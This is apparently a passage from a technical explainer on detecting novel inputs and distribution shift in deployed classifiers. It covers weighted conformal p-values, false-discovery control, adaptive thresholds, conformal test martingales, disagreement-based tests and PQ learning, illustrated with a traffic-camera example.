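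On one of the medical data sets, the detector using the ordinary p-value found 28% of anomalies without weights and none with them. Hennhöfer and Preisach split the data at random, so the non-anomalous examples had no systematic shift to correct. The experiment therefore measures how much weighting reduces detection, but gives little evidence about how well it corrects a real shift.

### What the weights assume

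Weighting requires overlap, meaning that any ordinary input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in the reference data. If the engineers had collected only daytime images, they would have no night scores to weight. So weighting can correct for a change in how often familiar conditions occur, but not for ordinary conditions that are missing from the reference data.

The conditions within each group must also stay the same. The weights 0.556 and 5 depend only on whether it is day or night, so they are correct only if December nights look like the nights in the calibration set. If December nights are also wet, the engineers need weights that account for rain. The correct answers must not change either, as they did when the city reclassified scooters.

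Finally, the weights themselves must be right, and engineers usually have to estimate them. Hennhöfer and Preisach train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If it assigns input x a probability r(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is

ŵ(x) = r(x)/(1 − r(x)) × (number of calibration inputs / number of deployment inputs).

With 100 images from each source, 50 from deployment and 10 from calibration would be taken at night. An accurate classifier would give a night image odds of 50 to 10 of coming from deployment, so the image's weight would be 5.

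In novelty detection, this method's weights should describe ordinary deployment inputs, but the unlabelled traffic also contains novel ones. If horses appear only in deployment, the classifier may learn to recognise them and give them enormous weights. If a horse's weight equals the total weight of the calibration set, its p-value can't fall below 0.5, and the correction would treat the horse as an ordinary part of the new mix. Hennhöfer and Preisach limit extreme weights by clipping them to the 5th and 95th percentiles. This reduces the problem, but makes the weights wrong when ordinary inputs really have shifted a lot.

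### Errors in the weights

Mistakes in the weights can cause false alarms or missed detections. In the example where night images all score highest, suppose the engineers think only 20% of deployment is at night. They give night images a weight of 2, and the overall false-alarm rate is 9.1% instead of 5%. If they think 80% is at night, they use a weight of 8, and the detector can't flag any night image at the 5% level.

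Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026), in *ConfHIT*, prove a bound on the extra false positives caused by estimating the weights. Their aim, in drug design, is to certify that a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property, which is mathematically similar to testing whether a batch contains an outlier. In their bound, the most harmful error is giving too little weight to calibration examples that score above the cut-off. Giving too much weight to examples below the cut-off also adds false positives, but the bound multiplies that error by the cut-off p-value, which is small for a strict test.

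The bound depends on the true weights, so engineers can't calculate it. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore suggest three checks:

- Compare averages. After weighting, the calibration images should have about the same average brightness, for example, as ordinary deployment images.
- Create a shift in data with known labels, estimate the weights as usual, and check that the p-values of ordinary examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
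- Vary the weights within a plausible range and see whether the decisions change.

None of these proves that the weights are right. Weights that match average brightness, for instance, may not account for rain. In the drug-design experiments, error rates stayed close to their targets with estimated weights and sometimes exceeded the targets without weights, especially when the target was strict. Laghuvarapu and colleagues judged the molecules with computer models, not laboratory tests.

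Weighting can also correct the bound on selective risk, with similar drawbacks. *Certify or Refuse* reports that a certificate based on estimated weights needs far more data than one based on the true weights, and that its validity depends on the assumed model of the shift. In its one test on real data, the method certified nothing. A later estimate suggested that it was right to certify nothing, because the system fell short of the required coverage at every error target tested, up to 20%.

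### Testing many inputs at once

An operator who reviews a whole day's images may want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. To keep this rate at or below q for m images, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m, then flags the k images with the lowest p-values.

The lower limit on weighted p-values is a bigger obstacle here. With 100 new images and q = 10%, the procedure can flag a night image with p = 0.048 only if it flags at least 48 images altogether.

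Weighting also breaks the usual proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The proof relies on a form of positive dependence among unweighted conformal p-values, meaning roughly that they tend to rise and fall together. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès pointed out that weighted p-values may lack this property. They devised an alternative, weighted conformalized selection, which does control the rate. Benjamini–Hochberg also controlled it in all their experiments, but they left open whether it always does.

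Lim proves that the procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration points and eight test points, the rate is 11.36% for a target of 10%. This can happen because all the p-values share one calibration set. If that set contains too few heavily weighted points by chance, many ordinary points get p-values that are too low at the same time, and the same shortage can push other p-values across the procedure's cut-offs.

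This example is about selection, where the task is to pick out items whose unknown outcome passes some threshold. It also requires extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest. In another example, there is nothing to find, so every alarm is false, and the false discovery rate is about 80.02% for a target of 80%. For outlier detection, Lim shows in a simplified model that the main cause of the excess in selection can't push the false discovery rate above its target if the weights are small enough relative to the calibration set. Numerical searches did find some excess with larger weights.

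Lim also searched for the worst cases and derived a rule of thumb. When the ratio B of the largest weight to the smallest is at most a tenth of the number of calibration points n, the relative excess stayed below

0.17 × √(Bm/(nq)).

For the day and night images, B is 9. Judging from the searches, with 10,000 calibration images, 100 new images and a 10% target, the rule gives a false discovery rate of at most about 11.6%. This limit is not guaranteed, and the proved bound is about ten times looser.

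Engineers who want a guarantee can run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the lower target given by Lim's bound, or use Jin and Candès's method. Lee and colleagues instead use e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 for ordinary inputs. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another, and Lee and colleagues extend their detector to shifted data by weighting. Their guarantee still assumes that the shift is known, and Lim's bound assumes known weights, so both need the weights to be correct.

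### Certifying groups of inputs

Engineers may also want to certify how accurate a classifier's answers are for particular groups of inputs and abstain for the rest. In *ShiftBench*, Salian (2026) compared nine methods for doing this under covariate shift on 38 real data sets. For each group, the methods decide whether to certify the classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. At the crossing, this might be the share of night images labelled "bicycle" that really show one. The protocol limits the probability of issuing even one false certificate across all the groups.

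*ShiftBench* reports no false certificates in 19,600 trials of borderline cases where certification would have been wrong. A test that used all of even a 1% error allowance would be expected to produce about 196. The methods may therefore be so cautious that they abstain for many groups that should be certified.

The benchmark also found that weighted conformal prediction may certify too readily if engineers use its lower bound directly to test positive predictive value. The weighted rank argument applies to a single new input, but positive predictive value is an average over a group, so the test must also allow for sampling error in the group's calibration data.

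### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Weights are of little use if the engineers can't tell how conditions are changing. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for this situation. It adjusts the detector's level after each input according to whether the last decision was a mistake:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target, α(t) is the level used at step t, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. Gibbs and Candès designed the method for prediction sets, where err(t) is 1 if the set omits the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a novelty detector, err(t) can be 1 if the detector flags an ordinary input and 0 if it accepts one, with novel inputs left out.

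If α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each false alarm lowers the level by 0.0095, and each ordinary image the detector accepts raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays steady when one ordinary image in 20 sets off an alarm.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T ordinary inputs,

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it is at or below 0, the detector flags nothing, so the level rises. Once it reaches 1, the detector flags everything, so the level falls. This gives the bound

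|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 5%, the average false-alarm rate over 10,000 ordinary images is between 4.04% and 5.96%. The proof requires no assumption about how the images arise, so they can depend on one another, change suddenly or come from an adversary. The guarantee also covers the city's decision about scooters, as long as the feedback follows the new rule.

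But the guarantee covers only the average, so the detector can still make many mistakes in a row. Suppose it first sees 1,000 ordinary images that all look familiar, with p-values above 0.55. Then an unusually dark evening lowers the p-values of ordinary images to 0.001.

| Period | Ordinary images | False alarms | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very familiar images | 1,000 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Dark evening | 58 | 58 | −0.001 |
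| Both periods | 1,058 | 58 (5.5%) | −0.001 |

The average is close to 5%, although the detector flagged all 58 images from the dark evening. It then needs about 100 ordinary images without a false alarm to return to the 5% level. Until then, it is less likely than intended to flag any image, including novel ones. A larger γ speeds up the recovery but makes the level less stable. The bound does not cover the detection rate.

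The method works only if someone finds out which inputs were ordinary. At the crossing, a person would have to review images, including some that the detector accepted, soon enough for the updates to be useful. Without this feedback, designers may be tempted to update the detector from its own decisions.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Vishnu Bindu Balachandran compares frozen detectors with ones that update themselves. The experiments cover 96 combinations of model and data, including images, text and documents. The basic score measures distance to the nearest stored examples, as at the crossing.

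With thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate, the frozen detectors flagged an average of 19.4% of ordinary test inputs. Thresholds set on held-out data from the test distribution gave 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the excess to a difference between training and test data in how much the features vary. Some of it may come from setting the thresholds on training data, since a model often scores the examples it was fitted to as more typical than new ones.

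A detector can try to adapt to changing conditions by adding the inputs it accepts to its stored examples. But if it accepts a horse by mistake, the next horse will look more familiar, and the detector can gradually learn to accept inputs it should flag. This effect was mild in Balachandran's tests. When novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, AUROC fell by an average of 0.026 compared with the frozen detector.

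Detectors that stored examples of supposed novelty did much worse. They added a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs that looked most novel, even when the batch had no novel inputs. In those batches they stored unusual but ordinary inputs, which made similar ones look novel later. AUROC fell by an average of 0.163, and more than 90% of the stored "novel" examples were ordinary. In a repeat with new random seeds, it fell by 0.114.

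Balachandran models this process with a simple equation. Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are wrong. The probability that the next one is wrong is about a + bρ, where b measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. The share settles where ρ = a + bρ, which gives

ρ = a/(1 − b)

if b is below 1 and the result is at most 1. The measured values were about 0.05 for a and 0.945 for b, for a predicted share of about 91%. If past mistakes had no effect, b would be 0 and only 5% of the stored examples would be wrong. The high value of b partly reflects the rule of storing a fixed share of every batch, so other designs could behave differently.

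The proposed remedy stops stored examples from influencing what the detector stores next. The detector compares each candidate only with a frozen reserve of ordinary inputs, using a frozen score, and converts the conformal p-value, p, into an e-value, 0.1 × p^(−0.9). The e-value must be at least 10 (a p-value of about 0.006 or less), and the cut-off is stricter when few candidates in a batch qualify. In the main experiments, the share of wrong examples never exceeded 11.1%, and the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%.

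This rule still assumes that ordinary inputs in deployment are exchangeable with the reserve. Balachandran met this condition by taking the reserve from held-out test data. If the reserve is out of date, more ordinary inputs will pass the test and enter the store. An adversary who controls only the novel inputs can't restart the feedback, but can make those inputs look ordinary enough to avoid detection.

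The stored examples also brought no benefit in these experiments. The controlled detector ranked inputs by its frozen score, so its AUROC couldn't change. It used half of its false-alarm allowance for comparisons with the stored examples, and its median detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than if it had used the whole allowance for the frozen score.

### Setting a threshold from unlabelled traffic

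Balachandran also proposes updating the threshold without labels or stored examples. Suppose the engineers know that at most 5% of traffic is novel, and they want a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They can set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 9.5% of all traffic. Even if every flagged input is ordinary, the false-alarm rate is then at most 9.5/95 = 10%. They also have to leave a margin for sampling error.

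This method allows ordinary inputs to differ from the calibration data, but it needs an upper limit on the share of novel inputs. Balachandran estimated that limit from the traffic, which requires a further condition that nobody can check without labels. In 1,695 tests where the frozen threshold's false-alarm rate had exceeded its target by at least a fifth, the new threshold's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and was never above 7.5%. The median detection rate was about two thirds of what a threshold set on ordinary test data would have achieved.

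Some loss of detection is unavoidable in the worst case, because a change in ordinary inputs can look exactly like the arrival of novel ones. Suppose 1,450 of 10,000 images score above the old 10% threshold. They might all be ordinary images whose scores have risen, or 950 might be ordinary and 500 novel, with the same spread of scores in both groups. The engineers can't tell which case they are in from unlabelled scores alone. To keep the false-alarm rate within 10% in the first case, they must raise the threshold until it flags only 1,000 of the 1,450 images. In the second case, this higher threshold catches about 69% of the novel images. If novel images made up 10% of the traffic instead of 5%, it would catch about 53%. The engineers could find out which case they were in by labelling some of the high-scoring images.

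## Testing from unlabelled data whether the calibration still holds

Labelling images takes time, so engineers usually look first for signs that something has changed. They can continuously compare recent images with the calibration images without labelling them. This may show that the calibration images no longer represent the images the detector now receives, but it cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the images themselves have not changed.

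### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test measures how much two batches of data differ and whether chance could explain the difference. At the crossing, one batch might be 1,000 calibration images and the other 200 images from the past day. Engineers can measure the difference in several ways:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of a single score. Black box shift detection applies it to the classifier's output probabilities.
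- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the inputs.
- A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to tell the batches apart, then measures its accuracy on images left out of its training.

To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the engineers can pool the images, split them at random into batches of 1,000 and 200, and measure the difference again. If they do this 999 times and the real difference is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 differences, the test rejects at the 5% level. The test applies the rank argument behind the conformal p-value to whole batches, and it again assumes only exchangeability.

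A rejection is evidence that the batches differ, but not that the system makes more mistakes. If the share of night images rises from 5% to 40%, a batch of 200 contains about 80 of them instead of 10, and any test that responds to brightness will reject, even though the classifier may still classify them all correctly.

The test can also miss a harmful shift. Suppose 1% of December images show a new kind of vehicle that the classifier always misreads. A batch of 20 images has an 82% chance of containing none, and such a batch looks like an ordinary one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects this shift at most 22% of the time, whatever statistic it uses. Larger batches help, but the system keeps answering inputs while each batch fills.

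In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out a further weakness of tests that compare summaries of the images. Different distributions can produce the same summary, so no such test can guarantee to catch every shift. They used a version of MMD to compare CIFAR-10 photographs with a newer collection on which classifiers do noticeably worse. With 50 new images, the test detected the shift 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

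*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in census data. After one shift, MMD raised an alarm every time, even though the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 percentage points.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. An operator who runs an independent test at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. A stricter daily level delays the first false alarm but doesn't prevent it, so a monitor that runs indefinitely needs a different kind of guarantee.

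### Betting against exchangeability

In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a method that updates its evidence with every input. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the data are not exchangeable. The gambler's wealth is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like wealth in a fair game.

1. An image arrives, and the monitor computes its p-value by ranking its score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random. Earlier deployment images join the comparison. If all the images are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fixed calibration set would make them dependent.
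2. Before seeing the p-value, the gambler chooses a bet, which is a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1.
3. The gambler's wealth changes by a factor of f(p). Since that factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, no bet makes money on average.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ.

One possible bet is f(p) = 1.5 − p, which pays off when p-values are low. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, one of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If a run of unfamiliar images all get p = 0.1, the wealth is about $79 after 13 images and $111 after 14. With δ = 1%, the threshold is $100, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourteenth image.

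Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches $100. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so their expected wealth is still at most $1. If the gambler reaches $100 with probability q, their expected wealth is at least $100q, because wealth is never negative. So q can't exceed 1%, even if the monitor runs forever.

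### How long an alarm takes

The count of 14 images in this example is correct if the gambler still has $1 when the shift begins. With ordinary images, the bet 1.5 − p multiplies wealth by 1 on average, but that average depends on a few large winnings, and typical wealth falls by about 4.4% per image. After 1,000 ordinary images, it is around 10⁻²⁰ dollars, and reaching $100 then takes about 149 images in a row with p = 0.1.

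*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a common remedy, the Simple Jumper. It divides the wealth among five bets, including one that stakes nothing, and moves a small share between them at each step. A bet that has been losing then has wealth from the others to stake when it starts winning.

Another remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in effect starts a new gambler with $1 before every image and adds up all the gamblers' wealth. If the alarm threshold is $20,000, the monitor runs for at least 20,000 ordinary images on average before a false alarm. A run of p-values of 0.1 sets off the alarm within 26 images, however long the monitor has been running. The guarantee is weaker, however, because false alarms will eventually occur.

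The growing comparison set can also slow detection. As it takes in images from after the shift, later images like them look less unusual, and their p-values gradually become more evenly spread again. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing methods of this kind are not optimal and gives examples with long delays under both types of guarantee.

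The monitor may also miss a shift if it uses the wrong bet. Suppose the p-values start alternating between 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is still 0.5, and the bet 1.5 − p multiplies wealth by 1.4 and then 0.6, a loss of 16% every two images. The Simple Jumper uses only straight-line bets like this one. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore adds curved bets, such as f(p) = 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1), which multiplies wealth by 1.46 at both 0.1 and 0.9. With this bet, the wealth passes $100 at the thirteenth image.

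### Monitoring a camera without labels

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested such monitors on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre of a runway. They trained a neural network to distinguish recent data from older data. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, and a bet on its predictions is fair. In their version, a correct prediction multiplies wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so wealth needs at least 13 correct predictions to reach 100.

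They ran one monitor on features of the images and another on features of the system's outputs. They expected a deteriorating camera to change only the images, and a new airport to change the outputs too, because its runway has a different width.

| Shift | Average samples until alarm, learned monitor | Average samples until alarm, conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 14.9 | 38.1 |
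| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

Each average covers 100 trials. The monitors identified the type of shift correctly and raised no false alarms in trials without a shift, although each trial ended after 200 samples. However, distinguishing between the two causes depends on the expected pattern, and a camera noisy enough to mislead the system would also change its outputs.

### Shifts that a system can adapt to

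A monitor that tests exchangeability will eventually respond to many harmless shifts. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these alarms by using the weighted p-values that correct a threshold for covariate shift. Their system runs two martingales at once. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours, much as the camera's detector does. The main one scores the model's prediction errors, so it needs the correct answers soon after each prediction.

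When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts estimating weights for the new mix of inputs. If the weights are right and the correct answers haven't changed, the weighted p-values remain evenly spread, and the main martingale has no tendency to grow. Prinster and colleagues interpret the combinations as follows:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | A shift in inputs that the weights can correct |
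| Grows | Grows | A shift in inputs too extreme to correct |
| Stays low | Grows | A change in the correct answers |

One test on medical spending data changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 predictions. The prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one did not.

They also brightened some CIFAR-10 test images. With the mildest change and over half of the images untouched, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted one reacted to a medium change without reaching its threshold, and raised an alarm at the most severe level, with 30% of images untouched. These results are averages over only five runs.

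The main martingale also detected changes in the correct answers faster than a method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss. On three data sets, it needed an average of 116 to 190 observations, while the other method needed 537 to 803. Both methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A frozen classifier can become unsafe without the main martingale raising an alarm. When winter makes wet roads more common, WATCH can give the wet calibration images more weight, and the weighted p-values will look ordinary. Prediction intervals that use the same weights can widen to allow for the extra errors, but a classifier with a frozen threshold will still make more errors among the images it accepts.

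The diagnosis can also be wrong if the input martingale misses a shift. To save computing time, WATCH stops adding inputs to its comparison set once it starts adapting. P-values computed against the same fixed set are dependent, so the exact false-alarm bound does not apply to this version.

### Disagreement as a sign of harm

Engineers can't count errors without labels, but they can check how firmly the training data determine the classifier's answers. Ginsberg and colleagues based their test, Detectron, on this idea. If another classifier can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers in deployment, the training data provide little support for either set of answers.

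1. The engineers take a small unlabelled batch from deployment.
2. They train new classifiers to keep giving the correct answers on the training data but to contradict the original classifier on the batch. Each training example counts for more than the whole batch, so agreement comes first.
3. They record the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the original.
4. They repeat the process with batches of held-out reference data, typically 100 times. The test raises an alarm if disagreement on the deployment batch exceeds the 95th percentile of these results.

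At the crossing, a new classifier might easily relabel bicycles in thick fog without contradicting the training data, but it could hardly do so in daylight.

The table shows how often Detectron and some other tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, detected three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is the newer collection of photographs, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the heart disease data come from several countries. The first figure in each cell is for batches of 10 and the second is for batches of 50. The Detectron row uses a version that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

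| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| MMD | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Uncertainty of several ordinary networks | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% | 13%, 64% |
| Detectron | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

Detectron's advantage with only ten inputs is large on two of the data sets. But all three shifts reduce accuracy, so these results don't show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts.

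Detectron assumes covariate shift, so the correct answer for any given input must stay the same. The new classifiers must also belong to the same family as the original. If that family is too limited, the new classifiers may be unable to disagree with the original even where it is wrong, and the test can miss a harmful shift. Disagreement also doesn't prove error, because the original classifier may be right about the foggy bicycles.

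### A test for models that can't be retrained

Detectron requires training new classifiers, which is impractical for some large pretrained models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular foundation models. These models take a table of labelled examples and a set of new rows, and predict the new rows' labels without further training.

The CALD method briefly adjusts only the last part of the model. The adjustment rewards correct answers on a fixed set of labelled reference examples, the anchor set, and changed answers on the unlabelled deployment batch. If the batch resembles the reference data, these goals conflict, and the error on the anchor set stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can change its answers there with less effect on the anchor set. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is unusually low.

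The test determines what is unusual by repeating the process with K calibration batches of reference data. The probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% for a 5% target with 50 batches. This bound assumes that an ordinary deployment batch is exchangeable with the calibration batches, and that the engineers fix all settings in advance. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose a learning rate for each data set, so the bound doesn't cover those results. They report that a single fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with false-alarm rates close to the bound.

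They tested 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. TabICL and TabPFN are the two foundation models they tested. GradOrth is a score based on the model's gradients.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
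| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL offers the best combination here, but its gain over the simple confidence score is modest. It also raised an alarm every time on two of the harmless shifts. The alarms on one of them may have been useful, since that shift lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why a monitor of this kind can't track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only when inputs that the model gets wrong become more or less common. The monitor also responds to changes among inputs that the model gets right, and without labels it can't distinguish the two kinds of change. Their proof that shifted batches produce lower anchor errors covers only very severe shifts. None of the ten data sets they checked met its conditions, although the effect behind the proof appeared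 in nine.

### A large change that leaves the p-values uniform

Exchangeable data give uniform p-values, but p-values can also be uniform when the data aren't exchangeable. *Conformal Blindness* (2026), also by Hallberg Szabadváry, constructs a change that no conformal martingale can detect from the p-values it receives.

A forecaster predicts y from x. Before the change, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Given x, y is then normal with mean x/2 and variance 0.75. The forecaster scores each pair by the density of y given x, which is the best possible score for prediction.

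1. The score depends only on the prediction error, y − x/2. Before the change, this error has mean 0 and variance 0.75.
2. Now move the means of x and y to 20 and 10 and keep their variances and correlation. The mean error is 10 − 20/2 = 0, and its variance is still 0.75.
3. The scores therefore have exactly the same distribution as before, and the p-values remain independent and uniform.
4. No bet on these p-values can tend to make money, whatever strategy the gambler uses.

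The same holds for any shift that moves the mean of y by half as much as the mean of x. Other shifts are easy to detect. If both means move to 2, the mean error becomes 2 − 2/2 = 1. In a simulation with 10,000 pairs before this change and 10,000 after it, the wealth grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. The wealth declined when the mean of x moved to 20 and the mean of y to 10, even though this shift is much larger.

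The forecaster's intervals stay valid and equally narrow after the undetected change, because the relation between x and y is the same. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the martingale detects only failures of exchangeability that disturb the p-values, and therefore the guarantee.

A detect-and-abstain system can lose some of its guarantees even when its p-values stay uniform. For example, if wet and dry roads produce the same distribution of novelty scores, an increase in wet roads leaves the p-values uniform but raises the selective risk.

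A different score can reveal the change. Mahalanobis distance, for example, puts the new mean 20 units from the original one. Engineers could combine several scores or run a separate martingale for each. But any combination may still miss some changes, and separate tests need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate down. The ideal score for detection compares the densities before and after the change, so computing it requires knowing the change in advance.

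Nobody knows how often such blind spots occur with the flexible models that engineers use in practice. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that perfect blind spots may be rare or impossible with these models, but warns that an adversary who knows the score and the original distribution might be able to construct one.

### When ordinary data are not exchangeable

A monitor can also raise alarms when nothing harmful has happened. Suppose a lorry waits at the crossing for 14 frames, and each frame gets p = 0.1. The wealth passes $100, although only one mildly unusual vehicle has appeared. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it assumes exchangeability and successive frames aren't exchangeable.

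In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this difficulty in forecasting systems that keep learning after deployment. They combined three frozen forecasting models with an adapter that corrects each forecast using recent errors. They monitored the adapter's own errors with a martingale and triggered protective action when the martingale grew. The labels came from the data stream as the actual values became known. The streams covered weather, traffic, electricity use and two sets of measurements from electricity transformers.

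The monitor was meant to have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it raised an alarm in all 135 runs on streams to which the researchers had added no faults. Those alarms may reflect real changes in the streams, so the researchers also replayed the errors through a standard martingale and checked the p-values directly. The martingale's wealth crossed the threshold in all 180 replays, and the p-values were clearly neither uniform nor independent.

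One cause was the overlap between forecasts. Each covers 96 steps, so successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes and have almost the same error scores. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where nothing changed and the scoring rule was exactly right.

| Outcomes in successive forecasts | Runs with a false alarm, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 2 or 3 |
| Shared, as in real forecasting | 58 or 59 |

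For a scoring rule that doesn't learn, using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap and restores the guarantee. On the real streams, the same step cut the share of replays with a crossing from 63–67% to 3–4%, but no theorem covers that result. The ranges come from three ways of breaking ties.

Learning can cause false alarms too. In another simulation, the adapter's scores rose slowly as its estimate of the normal amount of noise improved, and the monitor flagged the rise as a shift in all 60 runs. Holding the estimate fixed reduced this to between one and three runs. Doing so made no difference on the real streams. Most of the dependence there was already in the data, since even the errors of the frozen models, with no adapter, set off the martingale in all 45 runs.

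Adaptation can also hide a real change. After a lasting shift, the adapter corrected its forecasts within 96 steps, so its errors looked normal again. Another type of sequential detector found the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, and in none when it used the adapter's. It raised no alarms on matching streams without the shift. Scores from a frozen copy of the model can therefore work better, though dependence still undermines the formal guarantee.

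The response to an alarm may do more damage than the shift. When the adapter received feedback immediately, the full system's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, but this happened in only one run when the response did not include resetting the adapter's uncertainty. With delayed feedback, which is more realistic, it happened in two runs with the reset and three without it. But removing the reset still lowered forecast errors on the weather stream in all 20 repeats for each forecasting model. The study covers only one main adapter design and one forecast length, but its simulation of overlapping outcomes applies to any monitor that counts the same evidence repeatedly.

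### What an alarm or silence tells the operator

The false-alarm bound requires the data to be exchangeable only before a shift. It doesn't depend on what kind of shift might follow, so any alarm is evidence against exchangeability. The operator still has to rule out repeated frames or overlapping outcomes as the cause, and the alarm doesn't show whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

Silence is much harder to interpret than an alarm, because it depends on how likely the monitor was to detect the particular shift. Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the traffic has changed, and the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the monitor detects such a change 90% of the time, silence lowers their estimate to about 2.5%. If the change leaves the p-values uniform, an alarm is no more likely than before, and the estimate stays at 20%. The engineers can measure detection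 rates for shifts they can simulate, but not for those they haven't thought of, so they can't be sure from silence alone that the calibration still holds.

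## Abstention guarantees that hold for any test inputs

The calibration may have failed even when a monitor raises no alarm, so engineers might prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibration. Such guarantees exist for systems that can abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first one that covers a wide range of classifiers. Their method limits errors even if an adversary chooses every test input after inspecting the classifier. It needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment and assumes that the correct answers follow a rule from a known family.

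### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their setting PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples drawn i.i.d. from P and n unlabelled inputs drawn i.i.d. from Q. The two distributions can differ in any way, but the same rule f gives the correct answers for both. The theory covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a bicycle.

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set of inputs that it will accept. It succeeds if

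P(rejected) + Q(accepted and wrong) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the family of rules has VC dimension d, their algorithm rejects at most a share ε* of P, and at most 2ε* of Q is both accepted and wrong, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals on a line, d is 2. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the bounds are about 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With a million examples, they fall to about 1.5% and 3.1%.

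Some of this need for data is unavoidable. Without shift, the error of a good learner falls roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families and pairs of distributions, no PQ learner can do better than a multiple of √(d/n). To halve that bound, the engineers need about four times as many labelled examples, compared with twice as many without shift.

The error bound is also weak when the system accepts few inputs, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all deployment inputs, not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts only 5% of Q, a bound of 3.1% allows about 60% of its answers to be wrong.

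### Why the definition counts rejections on P

The guarantee limits rejections on the reference distribution P, even though the system will work on Q, because no useful method can promise few rejections on every Q. If deployment inputs have nothing in common with the training data, the system may have to reject them all. The limit on P rules out the trivial solution of always abstaining, and it amounts to a limit on the false-alarm rate before any shift.

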